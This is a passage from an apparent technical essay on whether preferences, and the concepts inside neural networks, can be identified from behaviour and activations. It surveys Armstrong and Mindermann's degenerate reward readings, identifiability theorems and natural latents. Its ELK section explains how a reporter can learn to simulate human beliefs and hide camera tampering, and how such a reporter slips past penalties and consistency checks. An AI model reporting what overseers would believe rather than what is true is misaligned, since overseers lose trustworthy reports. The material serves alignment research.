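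| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Follows a fixed list of choices | Anything |
| Reversed | −1 for fruit, 0 for cake | Flips the sign of every reward, then acts like the biased planner | Cake both times |

Most people would choose the first reading. Armstrong and Mindermann call the next three degenerate, because anyone can construct them mechanically from the behaviour. They prove that these three are always close to the simplest pair that fits. Let K be Kolmogorov complexity. A program for any fitting pair becomes a program for the behaviour if we add an instruction to run the planner on the reward. If that instruction takes a bits, then

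K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a

In the other direction, a program for the behaviour becomes a program for a degenerate pair with a little wrapping. For the indifferent pair, the wrapping is "ignore the reward and do this". For the rational pair, it is "give 1 to whatever this program would choose and 0 to everything else, then pick the highest". If the wrapping takes b bits, then

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + b ≤ K(p, R) + a + b

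This holds for every pair that fits, so a degenerate pair is at most a + b bits longer than the shortest one. The reversed pair also differs in length by only a few bits from the pair it reverses. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could design a language that gives the sensible pair a one-symbol name, which is another case of the invariance constant, but in ordinary programming languages a and b are small.

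Penalising running time doesn't help much either. The indifferent pair runs about as fast as the behaviour itself, and the other two can as well if the planner has access to the reward's program. Penalising only the reward still allows the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, and penalising only the planner still allows the other two, whose planners are trivial.

### Is the sensible reading longer?

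A pair within a constant of the simplest one can still be complex enough to reject, since a + b could easily exceed the 20 bits at which most people would drop a rival. If the sensible pair were the shortest way to produce the behaviour, the degenerate pairs would have to contain it, or something equally long, plus the wrapping. The sensible pair would then probably win on simplicity, even though the theorem would still be true.

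The argument therefore needs a second premise, that the sensible pair is noticeably longer than the behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this and give informal reasons for it. One is that a sensible reading has to include the size of every bias. In experiments on anchoring, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. In the degenerate readings, the gap between what people do and what would be best for them is the same in every situation, so it takes almost no bits to state. They also note that judgements about what counts as rational vary between cultures, between people, and even with the order of the questions. Another reason is that philosophers and economists have looked for a simple rule for extracting preferences from behaviour and have not found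 one.

These reasons show that the sensible pair is complicated, but the behaviour is also complicated because a brain produces it. The same construction works in physics, where we can treat the entire history of the universe as its "initial conditions" and add laws that do nothing. Few people conclude that simplicity is useless for finding laws, because good laws make the history much shorter to describe. If brains contained separate goals and planning, a sensible split could shorten the description of behaviour in the same way. If they don't, the bits used to specify the biases don't improve predictions, and a simplicity prior will discard them. So the second premise depends on how the behaviour is produced, which we can't determine from behaviour alone.

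### Looking inside, and assumptions about rationality

Armstrong and Mindermann give a poker example in which internal evidence would help. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat her only with one unlikely pair of cards, although he is playing very confidently. She calls. She may want the money, in which case she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls because it is above a half. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, in which case she estimates her chance from his confidence and calls because it is below a half. Two different programs could therefore produce the same choice.

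Someone who can see inside a network has to explain its internal computations as well as its outputs. The indifferent reading predicts that Alice will call but not the estimate she computes while deciding, so it would need extra bits to describe that estimate. This removes much of the advantage of the degenerate readings. But as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, the observer must know that a variable called "card estimate" really is one, and the variables in a trained network have no names.

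Even seeing everything inside a network doesn't rule out the reversed reading. Suppose a network scores each action and picks the one with the highest score. We can read the score as how much the network wants the action, or as how much it dislikes the action, if we add that it always picks what it dislikes most. Both readings describe the same mechanism, just as the same gate can be read as computing AND or OR. To choose between them, we have to assume that agents tend to pursue what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because observation alone can't establish them.

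Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes an optimistic and a pessimistic possibility for how many labelled examples would be needed to separate preferences from biases. In the optimistic case, a few examples, such as "people are at least weakly rational" and "this instance of anchoring is a bias", are enough for an algorithm to use psychology papers and novels as evidence about preferences. Without those examples, it may treat the same texts as just more behaviour to predict. In the pessimistic case, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate, so an algorithm would keep making mistakes wherever nobody had supplied labels. Anchoring, for instance, is formally very close to a taste and quite unlike hindsight bias.

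Economists and computer scientists usually make stronger assumptions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how much behaviour leaves undetermined even when the planner is known. With ten situations and two actions, behaviour supplies 10 independent numbers, while the rewards, the discount rate and the probabilities of moving between situations contain 211. The paper cites a proof that observing the agent in two sufficiently different environments determines the rewards up to a constant. This remedy requires knowing how the agent plans, so it doesn't extend to an agent whose irrationality is unknown. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the assumption of near-optimal behaviour and lets the person start out badly and improve. It assumes either that the person's average shortfall from the best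 fixed strategy shrinks towards zero, or that the person's choices converge on a pattern that favours better actions. It proves guarantees for some inference methods and shows that others can have none.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, consider a decoder that can read a network's activations from the start. In their example, people use a network to control a vault that holds a diamond. The network predicts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people choose the actions whose predicted video looks good. A thief could fool them by placing a fake picture in front of the camera. To predict the video correctly, the network must in some sense represent the theft, so people would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there.

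They train a decoder, which the report calls a reporter, to answer such questions from the predictor's activations. The training questions come from situations simple enough for people to know the answers. Two quite different reporters pass this training:

- The direct translator finds the variables that the predictor uses for the diamond and translates them into human terms.
- The human simulator finds the predicted video, works out what a person watching it would believe, and gives that as the answer.

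The translator and the simulator always agree in the simple situations. But if a thief fools the camera well enough, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe. If people make mistakes in the training answers, the simulator fits those answers better because it reproduces the mistakes.

A linear decoder that reads the full board from OthelloGPT's activations has 64 × 3 × 512 weights, or about 98,000. At eight bits per weight, that is nearly 800,000 bits. A decoder with access to the list of moves could replay the game with a page of code, perhaps 25,000 bits, and get every board right. If we preferred shorter decoders, we would choose the replay, although it reveals nothing about how the network represents the board.

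### Penalties and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues first expected a complexity penalty to favour the translator, because the simulator needs an entire model of how people reason, while the translator needs only a dictionary between two sets of concepts. But the simulator's length depends only on people, whereas the dictionary gets longer as the predictor's concepts move further from human ones, so past some point the simulator is shorter. For example, the dictionary's definition of "diamond" may be short if the predictor represents the world as solid objects, but very long if it represents the world as atoms or quantum fields.

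A penalty on computing time seems more promising. The simulator has to work through the human model to answer even one question, while the translator can look up results the predictor has already computed. But if the training situations are easy, the simulator's work takes a roughly fixed amount of time, and looking things up in a predictor with, say, ten trillion variables could take longer. Christiano and colleagues reply that harder training questions might make translation the fastest way to answer, but they leave open whether anyone could design a set of questions that does this.

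The translator might also be able to answer earlier in the predictor's computation. It can report a theft as soon as the predictor has computed that one occurs, while the simulator can't answer until the predictor has also computed whether any clue will appear on camera. This suggests penalizing reporters for using results that the predictor computes late. The penalty fails if a thief first rigs the camera and then steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can determine that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether it is safe. A reporter that stops as soon as it can predict either the truth or the belief will therefore report the belief.

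Other proposals fail in similar ways. A simulator needs only a predictor's videos, so it should work with many different predictors, and one could penalise reporters that work with too many. A simulator can avoid this penalty by memorising a short description of one predictor and giving nonsense for any other. Checking that answers are consistent across many situations would expose a simple simulator, but a more elaborate one could learn to keep its answers consistent. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, because the simulator gives the same answer whenever two videos match. But a reporter can earn that reward by using the predictor's internal state to randomise its answers.

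The researchers consider the worst case, so a counterexample only has to be possible, not likely. They describe the predictor built from ever deeper layers of physics as unrealistic, and they think a consistency check might still give honest translation a large advantage in computing time. Christiano put the chance that the worst-case problem is solvable at perhaps 50%. The counterexamples show that none of these penalties is guaranteed to work, but they don't show which reporter ordinary training would find.

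The argument about complexity requires translation to be longer than simulation. Access to the network's internals does not refute this, since the translator and the simulator both already have it, but it does let researchers test the two. When Nanda and colleagues edited the board represented in OthelloGPT's activations, the model's predictions followed the edited board, not the list of past moves. A decoder that reads the edited directions would therefore report the altered board, while one that replays the moves would report the original. For the vault, people would need a way to tell whether the predictor responds to an edit as it should, which is hardest when its concepts are unfamiliar.

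### Results since the 2021 report

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a formal version of the problem. In its setup, an honest answer is the one the agent considers most probable, but an evaluator rewards the agent for matching the evaluator's own best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally in all situations simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator. In one example, a network learns to judge code from an engineer's correct labels. It could learn to detect bugs or to predict what the engineer would say, and these differ only on bugs the engineer would miss.

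The second result applies to training that depends only on behaviour and doesn't favour any agent over others that perform equally well. A simplicity prior can favour one of them, so the theorem doesn't rule out a prior that picks the honest agent. Friedl and colleagues also suggest using interpretability to provide feedback. The ambiguity remains even though they assume that people and the agent share the same variables, which removes the mismatch of concepts that made translation so long in the vault example.

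*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model under evaluators of varying quality, then asking it in use to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. This gives the model a trend to extend beyond the best evaluator it has seen, but it could instead learn to simulate that evaluator. Christiano and colleagues made the same objection to several schemes for improving the training answers, arguing that a better evaluator catches more tampering, but a reporter that imitates it still misses whatever the evaluator would miss.

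### A model of the world with fixed dynamics

If the trouble is that the network chooses its own concepts, its designers could try choosing them instead. Suppose we want a model of the world in which we can find diamonds. We write a quantum chemistry simulator, so we know what every part of its state means. We then search for an initial state and rules for reading observations off the simulation that together reproduce everything our instruments have recorded. Since we wrote the dynamics, we expect to be able to find the diamonds by inspecting the state.

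But enough simulated atoms can form a computer. The search could find an initial state that contains a computer running some other model of the world, along with rules for reading predictions from its output. That model might predict better than our simulator, which leaves out gravity, and it could be much shorter than a list of every atom on the planet. The simulated atoms would still obey the chemistry we wrote, but they would no longer represent the planet's atoms.

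Building the computer takes a fixed number of bits, like the interpreter in the invariance theorem, and with enough data even a small saving per observation adds up to more than that. So the argument requires that the fixed part be flexible enough to run other programs, and that some other program describe the data more briefly. The second condition is very likely to hold when the dynamics are approximate. If they were exact, the outcome would depend on whether the search could find a shorter description than the planet's full initial state.

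Designers can avoid the first premise by restricting what the network can do. A convolutional layer, common in image recognition, applies the same small filter at every position, so training can't make it use a different filter for each part of the picture. Looser designs offer less protection. "Long Short-Term Memory", the 1997 paper that introduced a network with dedicated memory cells, warns that early in training the network tends to use those cells as constant offsets instead of memory. Another response is to leave the search unrestricted but look for information that many good models of the data share, which is also the idea behind natural latents.

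The argument already assumes a complete view of every atom, so it holds even if we can see inside the network, though seeing inside does make the failure detectable. Someone who searched the simulated state for a diamond in a known place would find computer parts there, or nothing, and moving a few of the simulated atoms would disrupt the predictions in ways that moving a few atoms of a real diamond could not. They would know that the intended reading was wrong, but would still have to work out what the program running on the simulated computer represents.

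## Theorems on recovering hidden variables

Preferring the shortest description can give the wrong account of a person's goals or of what a network represents. Statisticians usually start from the more specific assumption that hidden variables, such as the positions and colours of objects, produce the data through a mixing function. They then try to prove how far the data determine the variables and the function. For a network, the activations are the data, the quantities it represents are the hidden variables, and the code is the mixing function. The hidden variables are identifiable if unlimited data would determine them uniquely or up to a specified set of harmless changes.

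### A tie between rotations

Suppose two hidden variables, s₁ and s₂, are independent and each follows the standard bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. The probability density of a pair of values is

p(s₁, s₂) = (1/2π) e^(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2)

This depends only on the pair's distance from the origin. Now rotate every pair by an angle θ:

t₁ = s₁ cos θ − s₂ sin θ
t₂ = s₁ sin θ + s₂ cos θ

Rotation preserves distances, so t₁² + t₂² equals s₁² + s₂², and the new variables have the same distribution as the old ones and are also independent of each other. For example, when θ is 30°, the pair (2, 0) becomes (1.73, 1). A network that stores s₁ and s₂ with one linear code therefore produces the same activations as a network that stores t₁ and t₂ with a rotated code. Every angle gives another reading of these activations, and more data can't distinguish between these readings.

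*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) uses a count of unknowns to explain why different rotations of Gaussian variables fit the data equally well. Apart from their averages, Gaussian data are fully described by their variances and covariances. Two mixed variables have two variances and one covariance, but the mixing matrix has four unknown entries, so the angle of rotation remains undetermined. With 512 Gaussian variables in 512 activations, there would be 262,144 unknown entries and only 131,328 variances and covariances to determine them.

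Simplicity does little to break this tie, because someone who started from t₁ and t₂ would describe s₁ and s₂ as the rotated pair. The same problem arises with "grue".

### Breaking the tie with non-Gaussian variables

If s₁ and s₂ are instead fair coin tosses, scored as +1 and −1, their four possible pairs form the corners of a square. Rotating the square by 45° moves the corners onto the axes. The new variables are uncorrelated but no longer independent, because whenever one is nonzero the other must be zero. The variables stay independent only under rotations by multiples of 90°, which just swap them or flip their signs.

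Independent component analysis (ICA) generalises this. It assumes that the data are a linear mixture of independent sources, of which at most one is Gaussian. The data then determine the sources up to their order, sign, scale and starting point (Forré, 2026, *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*). The problem is therefore well posed up to relabelling, on the scale used for the logic gate. Statisticians proved the main result in the 1950s, and it became widely known in the 1990s.

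A two-variable version of the proof that Hyvärinen and colleagues give is short. Standard preprocessing reduces any linear mixture to an unknown rotation, possibly with a reflection. Let t₁ and t₂ be a second independent pair, related to the sources by a rotation through θ. Because t₁ and t₂ are independent, the logarithm of their joint density is a function of t₁ plus a function of t₂, so differentiating it once by each variable gives zero. Writing the same density in terms of s₁ and s₂, whose separate densities are p₁ and p₂, turns this into

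sin θ cos θ · [(log p₁)″(s₁) − (log p₂)″(s₂)] = 0

Because the two sources vary independently, the bracket can be zero everywhere only if both second derivatives equal the same constant. The log densities are then parabolas, so both sources are Gaussian. For any other sources, sin θ cos θ must be zero, so θ is a multiple of 90°. This version requires smooth densities, but the full theorem also covers sources without them, such as coin flips.

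A sum of independent variables tends to look more Gaussian than the variables themselves, so in practice algorithms search for the directions in which the data look least Gaussian. Forré also proves that the sources can still be recovered when the measurements contain Gaussian noise, provided that no source has a Gaussian component and that there are few enough sources to be distinguished in the mixture.

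Linear mixing is a simplicity assumption, since it allows only the simplest family of codes. Independence and non-Gaussianity are assumptions about the variables, and they can be false however simple the code is. For example, the squares of an Othello board are not independent, because a disc on one square makes discs on the neighbouring squares more likely.

### What goes wrong when mixing is nonlinear

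The proof depends on linearity. Without it, the same data can be explained by many different pairs of independent sources. Darmois described a construction that shows this in 1952, and Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised it in 1999. Take people's heights and weights, and replace each weight by its rank among people of the same height, from 0 for the lightest to 1 for the heaviest. At every height the ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so rank is independent of height, and the two together reproduce the data exactly. But we could equally have started with height plus weight, or some other combination, and ranked people who share the same value of that. Each choice gives a different pair of independent sources. Requiring non-Gaussian sources doesn't help, because a nonlinear code can stretch each source into any distribution.

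*On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) describes a related construction that brings back the rotation ambiguity. Suppose a shape's position and size in a picture are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. We can map each onto a standard bell curve by matching percentiles, rotate the pair by 45°, and map both back. A position of 0.50 and a size of 0.84 become 0 and 1 on the bell curves, −0.71 and 0.71 after the rotation, and 0.24 and 0.76 after mapping back. The new variables have the same distribution as the old ones, but each depends on both position and size.

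*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that for any two or more independent continuous variables, infinitely many one-to-one transformations leave the joint distribution unchanged while making every new variable depend on every old one. A method that uses only the data can't determine which set of variables produced it, so it can't guarantee a disentangled representation, in which each number tracks a single factor such as position or size.

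They then trained more than 12,000 networks on seven image datasets, using six methods designed to find such representations. The random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify the good networks without labels for the true factors. Concept extraction from trained networks has the same limit. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) notes that independence and a deterministic mixing function are not enough for any meaningful guarantee.

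The theorem allows any mixing function, even a contrived one. As with translation between collections of images, a simplicity prior could rule out the scrambled reading, because that reading adds two percentile conversions and a rotation to the original code. This prior helps only if the code is in fact simpler when described in terms of position and size. Locatello and colleagues accept that real data may have structure that suitable assumptions could exploit, but their experiments suggest that the biases built into ordinary networks and training methods are too weak, or of the wrong kind, to recover the hidden variables reliably.

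### Watching the variables change

Recovery becomes possible again when we also observe an auxiliary variable, such as the time at which each data point arrived or the group it came from. Suppose two independent Gaussian sources both have variance 1 in the morning, but have variances of 1 and 4 in the afternoon. A reading rotated by 45° fits the morning data perfectly. In the afternoon, its two variables have a covariance of ½ × (1 − 4) = −1.5, so they are no longer independent and the reading fails. The code has to be the same all day, and no rotation other than a swap or a sign flip works in both halves.

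The idea extends to nonlinear codes. Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch a proof for data divided into segments, where the code stays fixed but the distribution of each source changes in a regular way from one segment to the next. The log density of a data point has one term for each source and one for the way the code stretches space. The last term is the same in every segment, so subtracting the log density in one segment from that in another leaves only the sources' terms. With n sources and at least n + 1 segments that differ enough, this gives n linear equations. Solving them gives a function of each source up to linear mixing, which linear ICA can then undo. In the simplest models this function is the square, so the method recovers each source's magnitude but not its sign.

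This approach relies on extra evidence and on the assumption that the sources vary independently within each segment, rather than on a preference for certain codes, such as simple ones. Interpretability researchers can readily use it because they choose a network's inputs and know, for example, the language or subject of each text. They still have to check that the network uses the same code throughout. If it stored French and English differently, the subtraction would no longer remove the unknown term.

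### Restricting the code

Another approach is to limit the mixing function directly without requiring it to be linear. The right limit is hard to choose, because one that is too strict can make the function linear anyway. For example, a smooth mixing function that neither adds nor removes dimensions and preserves all small distances can only rotate, reflect and shift its inputs. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) proposes a weaker condition: changing one hidden variable must move the data at right angles to the movements that the other variables cause, but the size of the movement can vary. According to the review *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025), this assumption rules out certain classes of false solution.

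The review also covers codes built from linear pieces, and codes with anchor features, which are data coordinates that depend on only one hidden variable and so show it without interference from the others. Other results rely on the kind of sparsity that Shrestha and colleagues assume. This sparsity helps distinguish the original variables from rotated versions, because rotating the variables usually makes each of them affect more coordinates.

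These are simplicity assumptions, and they are stricter than a prior, which data can overrule. A theorem of this kind guarantees nothing about a code outside the permitted family. The assumptions are also more specific than a general preference for short programs, because they specify how the code is simple.

*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) assumes that the hidden variables are never negative and are usually small, that activations are never negative, and that there are exactly as many neurons as variables. Among the networks that perform best at classification, it selects the one with the lowest energy, meaning the smallest average squared activation. It proves that if the variance of the activations is held fixed, each neuron in this network must represent exactly one variable.

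Two variables with mean 1 and variance 1 show why. A neuron that copies one of them has variance 1 and mean 1, so its average squared activation is 1 + 1² = 2. A neuron that adds the two with equal weights of 0.71 also has variance 1, but its mean is 1.41 and its average squared activation is 3. Mixing costs energy, whereas for variables centred on zero both neurons would cost the same and the rotation tie would return. (How often features line up with neurons in trained networks is an empirical matter.)

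Zhou and Klindt also treat networks that compress many variables into fewer dimensions. If at most k variables are nonzero at a time, any two settings differ in at most 2k variables. The variables can then be recovered as long as the compression never maps a nonzero difference of that kind to zero, because no two permitted settings can produce the same activation. This helps explain how a sparse autoencoder could find more features than a layer has neurons. The guarantee applies only if the activations keep as many dimensions as the classification task depends on. With fewer dimensions, the best code is generally nonlinear and the guarantee no longer holds. In simulations where the task depended on eight dimensions, nonlinear encoders outperformed linear ones whenever there were fewer than eight neurons.

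### What training to classify determines

In many networks, including most language models, the last layer produces an activation f(x) for the input x, and each possible output y has its own list of weights, g(y). The probability of an output is proportional to e^(f(x)·g(y)), where the dot means multiplying f(x) and g(y) entry by entry and adding the results. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves that if two networks of this kind give exactly the same probabilities, their last-layer activations differ only by an invertible linear transformation.

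To see why, divide the probability of output A by that of output B, which cancels the constant of proportionality, and take logarithms. If the networks agree, then for every input

(g′(A) − g′(B)) · f′(x) = (g(A) − g(B)) · f(x)

where the dashes mark the second network. Each pair of outputs supplies one linear equation. With M independent equations, where M is the number of entries in the activation, we can solve for f′(x) as a fixed matrix times f(x).

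This requires at least M + 1 possible outputs, which Roeder and colleagues call a diversity condition. Language models easily have enough, with tens of thousands of word fragments as possible outputs. OthelloGPT has too few, because Othello has only 60 squares on which a player can move. Its outputs therefore constrain at most 59 of the 512 dimensions of its last layer, and the other dimensions could differ arbitrarily between two networks that make identical predictions.

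Exact agreement is also a demanding requirement. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs pairs of models whose output probabilities are very close but whose representations are highly dissimilar. This can happen partly because the proof relies on ratios of probabilities. Changing an output's probability from one in a million to one in a billion hardly affects the quality of the predictions, but changes its ratio to another output's probability a thousandfold. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) therefore measures closeness by the logits, the scores a network computes before converting them into probabilities.

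*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) finds that the guarantee for earlier layers depends on how much the later layers stretch or shrink distances. If the later layers map very different activations to almost the same output, it is hard to tell from the output which activation the network produced.

Roeder and colleagues compare one network with another, and both could represent something other than the variables that produced the data. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) connects a classifier's activations to those variables. It assumes that the true variables are points on a sphere, clustered around a centre for each class, with enough classes spread widely enough. It also assumes that different points always produce different inputs, though the function that produces them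 can be arbitrarily nonlinear. If training reaches the best possible performance, the network recovers the points up to a linear transformation. The labels don't have to be meaningful, and the result also holds when every training example has its own label.

In simulations, a linear decoder explained 99.8% of the variation in five hidden variables. This fell to 82.1% with twenty variables, and to 65.5% when the points were packed tightly around their centres. The theorem covers all these cases, so the shortfall comes from finite data and imperfect training. On a collection of images of coloured shapes, the correlation between an object's true size and a linear decoder's estimate was 0.21 using raw pixels and 0.99 using a trained network's representations. Reizinger and colleagues left out variables such as orientation, which are circular and may not fit a linear code.

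These theorems recover the true variables up to a linear transformation because the designers allow only weighted sums in the network's last step and assume that the true variables relate to the classes in the same way. The network can otherwise use any code, so the result doesn't depend on a preference for simple ones. This partly supports starting with linear codes near the output of a network. The theorems don't determine which directions to read, because an arbitrary linear transformation can be any of the rotations that are equally good in the Gaussian case. Choosing among those rotations requires a further assumption, such as sparsity.

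### Recovering groups of variables

Some quantities, such as position on the weekday circle, take several numbers to represent, so it makes little sense to try to recover each number separately. Existing theorems show that such groups of numbers, called blocks, can be recovered under certain assumptions, though the coordinates inside each block remain undetermined. One theorem assumes that the blocks are independent of each other. Another assumes that the data is a sum of separate contributions, one from each block, which is a simplicity assumption about the code.

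Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, ask whether the remaining ambiguity matters for editing a network. They take the blocks as given and assume that each corresponds to one human concept. They prove that any reversible change of coordinates within blocks, followed by any reordering of the coordinates, preserves the effect of every edit that sets a whole block, provided the researcher tracks where each coordinate went. Any other reversible change breaks the correspondence for at least one set of concepts.

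Their example of a harmful change uses two binary variables, x₁ and x₂, and replaces x₁ with a variable that is 1 when the two differ. This loses no information, but setting x₁ to 0 now means copying x₂ into the new variable, so an edit that used to set one concept to a fixed value now depends on the value of the other.

They also trained eleven small networks on artificial data with two blocks, and kept the five that reconstructed the data well. Edits worked out in one network had nearly the intended effects in the other four, with errors of at most about 1.2% of the data's variation. A researcher who wants to change the day of the week only needs to know which plane contains the circle, but finding that plane in a real network requires methods other than the theorem.

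### Natural latents

All these theorems compare a network's variables with the true ones, or with those of a similar network. People also want to translate between a network's concepts and their own, when neither set can be assumed to be the true one. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for variables that such a translation would preserve. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables, or latents.

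A latent Λ satisfies mediation if X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know Λ, so that Λ accounts for everything they have in common. For example, if X₁ and X₂ are two batches of rolls of a loaded die, the die's bias is a mediator, because once we know the bias, seeing one batch doesn't help us predict the other.

A latent Λ satisfies redundancy if each part alone determines it, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. For example, a bicycle's colour is redundant across small patches of its photograph if every patch shows the colour.

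Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it satisfies both conditions. Their usual example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We can determine the temperature very precisely from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once we know it, the detailed motions of the molecules in two distant portions are unrelated.

The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant latent, and the exact case has a short proof. Let Λ be a mediator and Λ′ a redundant latent, so that Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Given any value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Since both equal Λ′, Λ′ is independent of itself given that value of Λ. A variable that is independent of itself must be constant, so each value of Λ allows only one value of Λ′, and Λ′ is a function of Λ.

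If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's is any mediator, Alice's latent is therefore a function of Bob's, so Bob's model contains the information in Alice's concept. Redundancy is also necessary for this guarantee. Bob can use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, since each trivially mediates between the two, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if each part alone determines her latent. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other.

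### Allowing for errors

Few real variables meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the failures in bits. The mediation error, ε_med, is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once we know Λ. The redundancy error, ε_red, is the largest uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after seeing only one of the two parts. For two parts of the world, the uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ then satisfies

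H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

The bound follows from adding up three possible sources of error. Λ can fail to determine Λ′ because X₁ does not quite determine Λ′, because X₂ does not quite determine Λ′, or because X₁ and X₂ share information that Λ does not capture.

In the worked example, Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, then repeats the process. Before the first flip, she considers every bias equally likely. The bias is an exact mediator between the two batches. The majority result is almost redundant, since the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about which side came up more often in the first. The theorem implies that the bias determines the first majority to within about 0.12 bits, compared with one bit for a fair toss. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from coins that are nearly fair.

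The error bound grows with the number of parts, so it is weak if we treat each flip or molecule as a separate part. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping them into a few large chunks.

Many pairs of variables have no interesting natural latent. An exact one exists only if the two variables are independent given some quantity that can be computed exactly from each of them. Two Gaussian measurements with a correlation of 0.9 share about 1.2 bits of information, but no quantity that varies can be computed exactly from each measurement separately. Small amounts of noise can therefore destroy an exact natural latent, so the size of the errors matters.

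### Which parts of a network's code this settles

Both conditions concern how information is spread across the world, not how simple a description is, and they still hold if we rename the values of a latent in any reversible way. Natural latents therefore avoid the arbitrary choice of description language that made Müller's search for a natural computer fail.

This independence from language also limits what we can learn about codes from the conditions. If temperature in degrees is a natural latent, so is temperature with its values shuffled according to a secret table. The theorem guarantees that a translation between the two exists, but it could be as hard to find as the key to a good cipher. The conditions also give no reason to prefer "mine" to "black" in OthelloGPT.

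The theorem does constrain what a good predictor must contain. Suppose a model summarises the first 30 moves of an Othello game well enough to predict the rest as accurately as the full list of moves would. Its summary is then a mediator between the early and the late moves. If the game fills the board, the early moves and the late moves each determine which squares were empty after move 30. The set of empty squares is therefore redundant, and the summary must determine it, whatever code the model uses. The early moves also determine the colours of the discs at that point, but the late moves generally don't, so this argument can't show that the model represents the colours.

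### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth and Lorell see natural latents as a step towards explaining why different minds often arrive at the same concepts. They point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests that babies have mostly narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear the word. They also cite human-interpretable structure in neural networks and similarities between separately trained models. Under the natural abstraction hypothesis, such agreement is expected because the world itself favours certain concepts and a wide range of minds will learn them.

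Critics of the hypothesis include Nate Soares, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner. Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote the longer critique, a 2023 review of the research. They argued that the theorems published by then did not support the hypothesis's main claims, in particular the claim that different minds would learn the same abstractions. They also wanted more precise definitions and more experiments.

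The 2025 theorems answer part of this, because they define natural latents exactly, apply to as few as two observations, and give explicit error bounds. Alice and Bob need to agree only about the two parts of the world in question. But the theorems concern translation and do not prove that minds converge. Wentworth and Lorell offer only an intuitive argument for this. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a system with limited capacity has a reason to store it. It is also the largest redundant latent, so a system that can't rely on any single observation has a reason to track it.

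That argument is plausible for something like temperature. It is weaker for concepts with fuzzy or disputed boundaries, where the errors could be large. Calculating those errors requires first choosing how to divide the world into parts. Alice and Bob are assumed to agree on this division, but a researcher studying an unfamiliar network has to guess it, and a different division can make different latents natural.

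Thane Ruthenis's research agenda, *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models* (2025), depends on the world having enough of this structure to build on. It aims for an algorithm that constructs a model of the world, separate from any agent that would act on it, and organises the model as a hierarchy of abstractions that people can understand. If the world does have enough of this structure, such a model would contain the information in many human concepts. The algorithm would also have to encode that information in a way people can work out, which requires some form of simplicity as well as natural latents.

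## Blind attempts to decode files of unknown format

The theorems on hidden variables describe what unlimited data would determine if certain assumptions held. A more practical test is to give people a single file without telling them its format and see how much they can work out. In 2022, users of the forum LessWrong argued about how much anyone could learn from such a file.

The argument grew out of Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story in which the stars begin to flicker and send Earth one bit per second. People notice that each group of 32 bits resembles the group before it and the one 512 groups earlier, so the message seems to be a grid with 512 columns and 32 bits in each cell. It stops after 256 rows, and another grid arrives ten years later. By comparing successive grids, physicists work out much of the physics of the senders' universe. Yudkowsky's moral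 is that human scientists, even Einstein, learn far less from evidence than it allows. In theory, one more bit can be expected to rule out up to half of the remaining probability.

### Structure, formats and meaning

One side of the LessWrong dispute held that compressing a file reveals its structure. Its main defender considered files of more than a million bytes that a simple tool can shrink to under half their size but no well-known tool can shrink to under a tenth. Barring deliberate tricks, the defender predicted that they could write a decompressor that, together with the compressed data, took up less space than the simple tool's output and contained readable information about how the data were organised. The Hutter Prize, a competition to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia, inspired this prediction. One of the best programs in the competition compresses well partly because its author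 built in facts about English. It handles capital letters separately and looks words up in a dictionary that gives the shortest codes to the first 80 entries.

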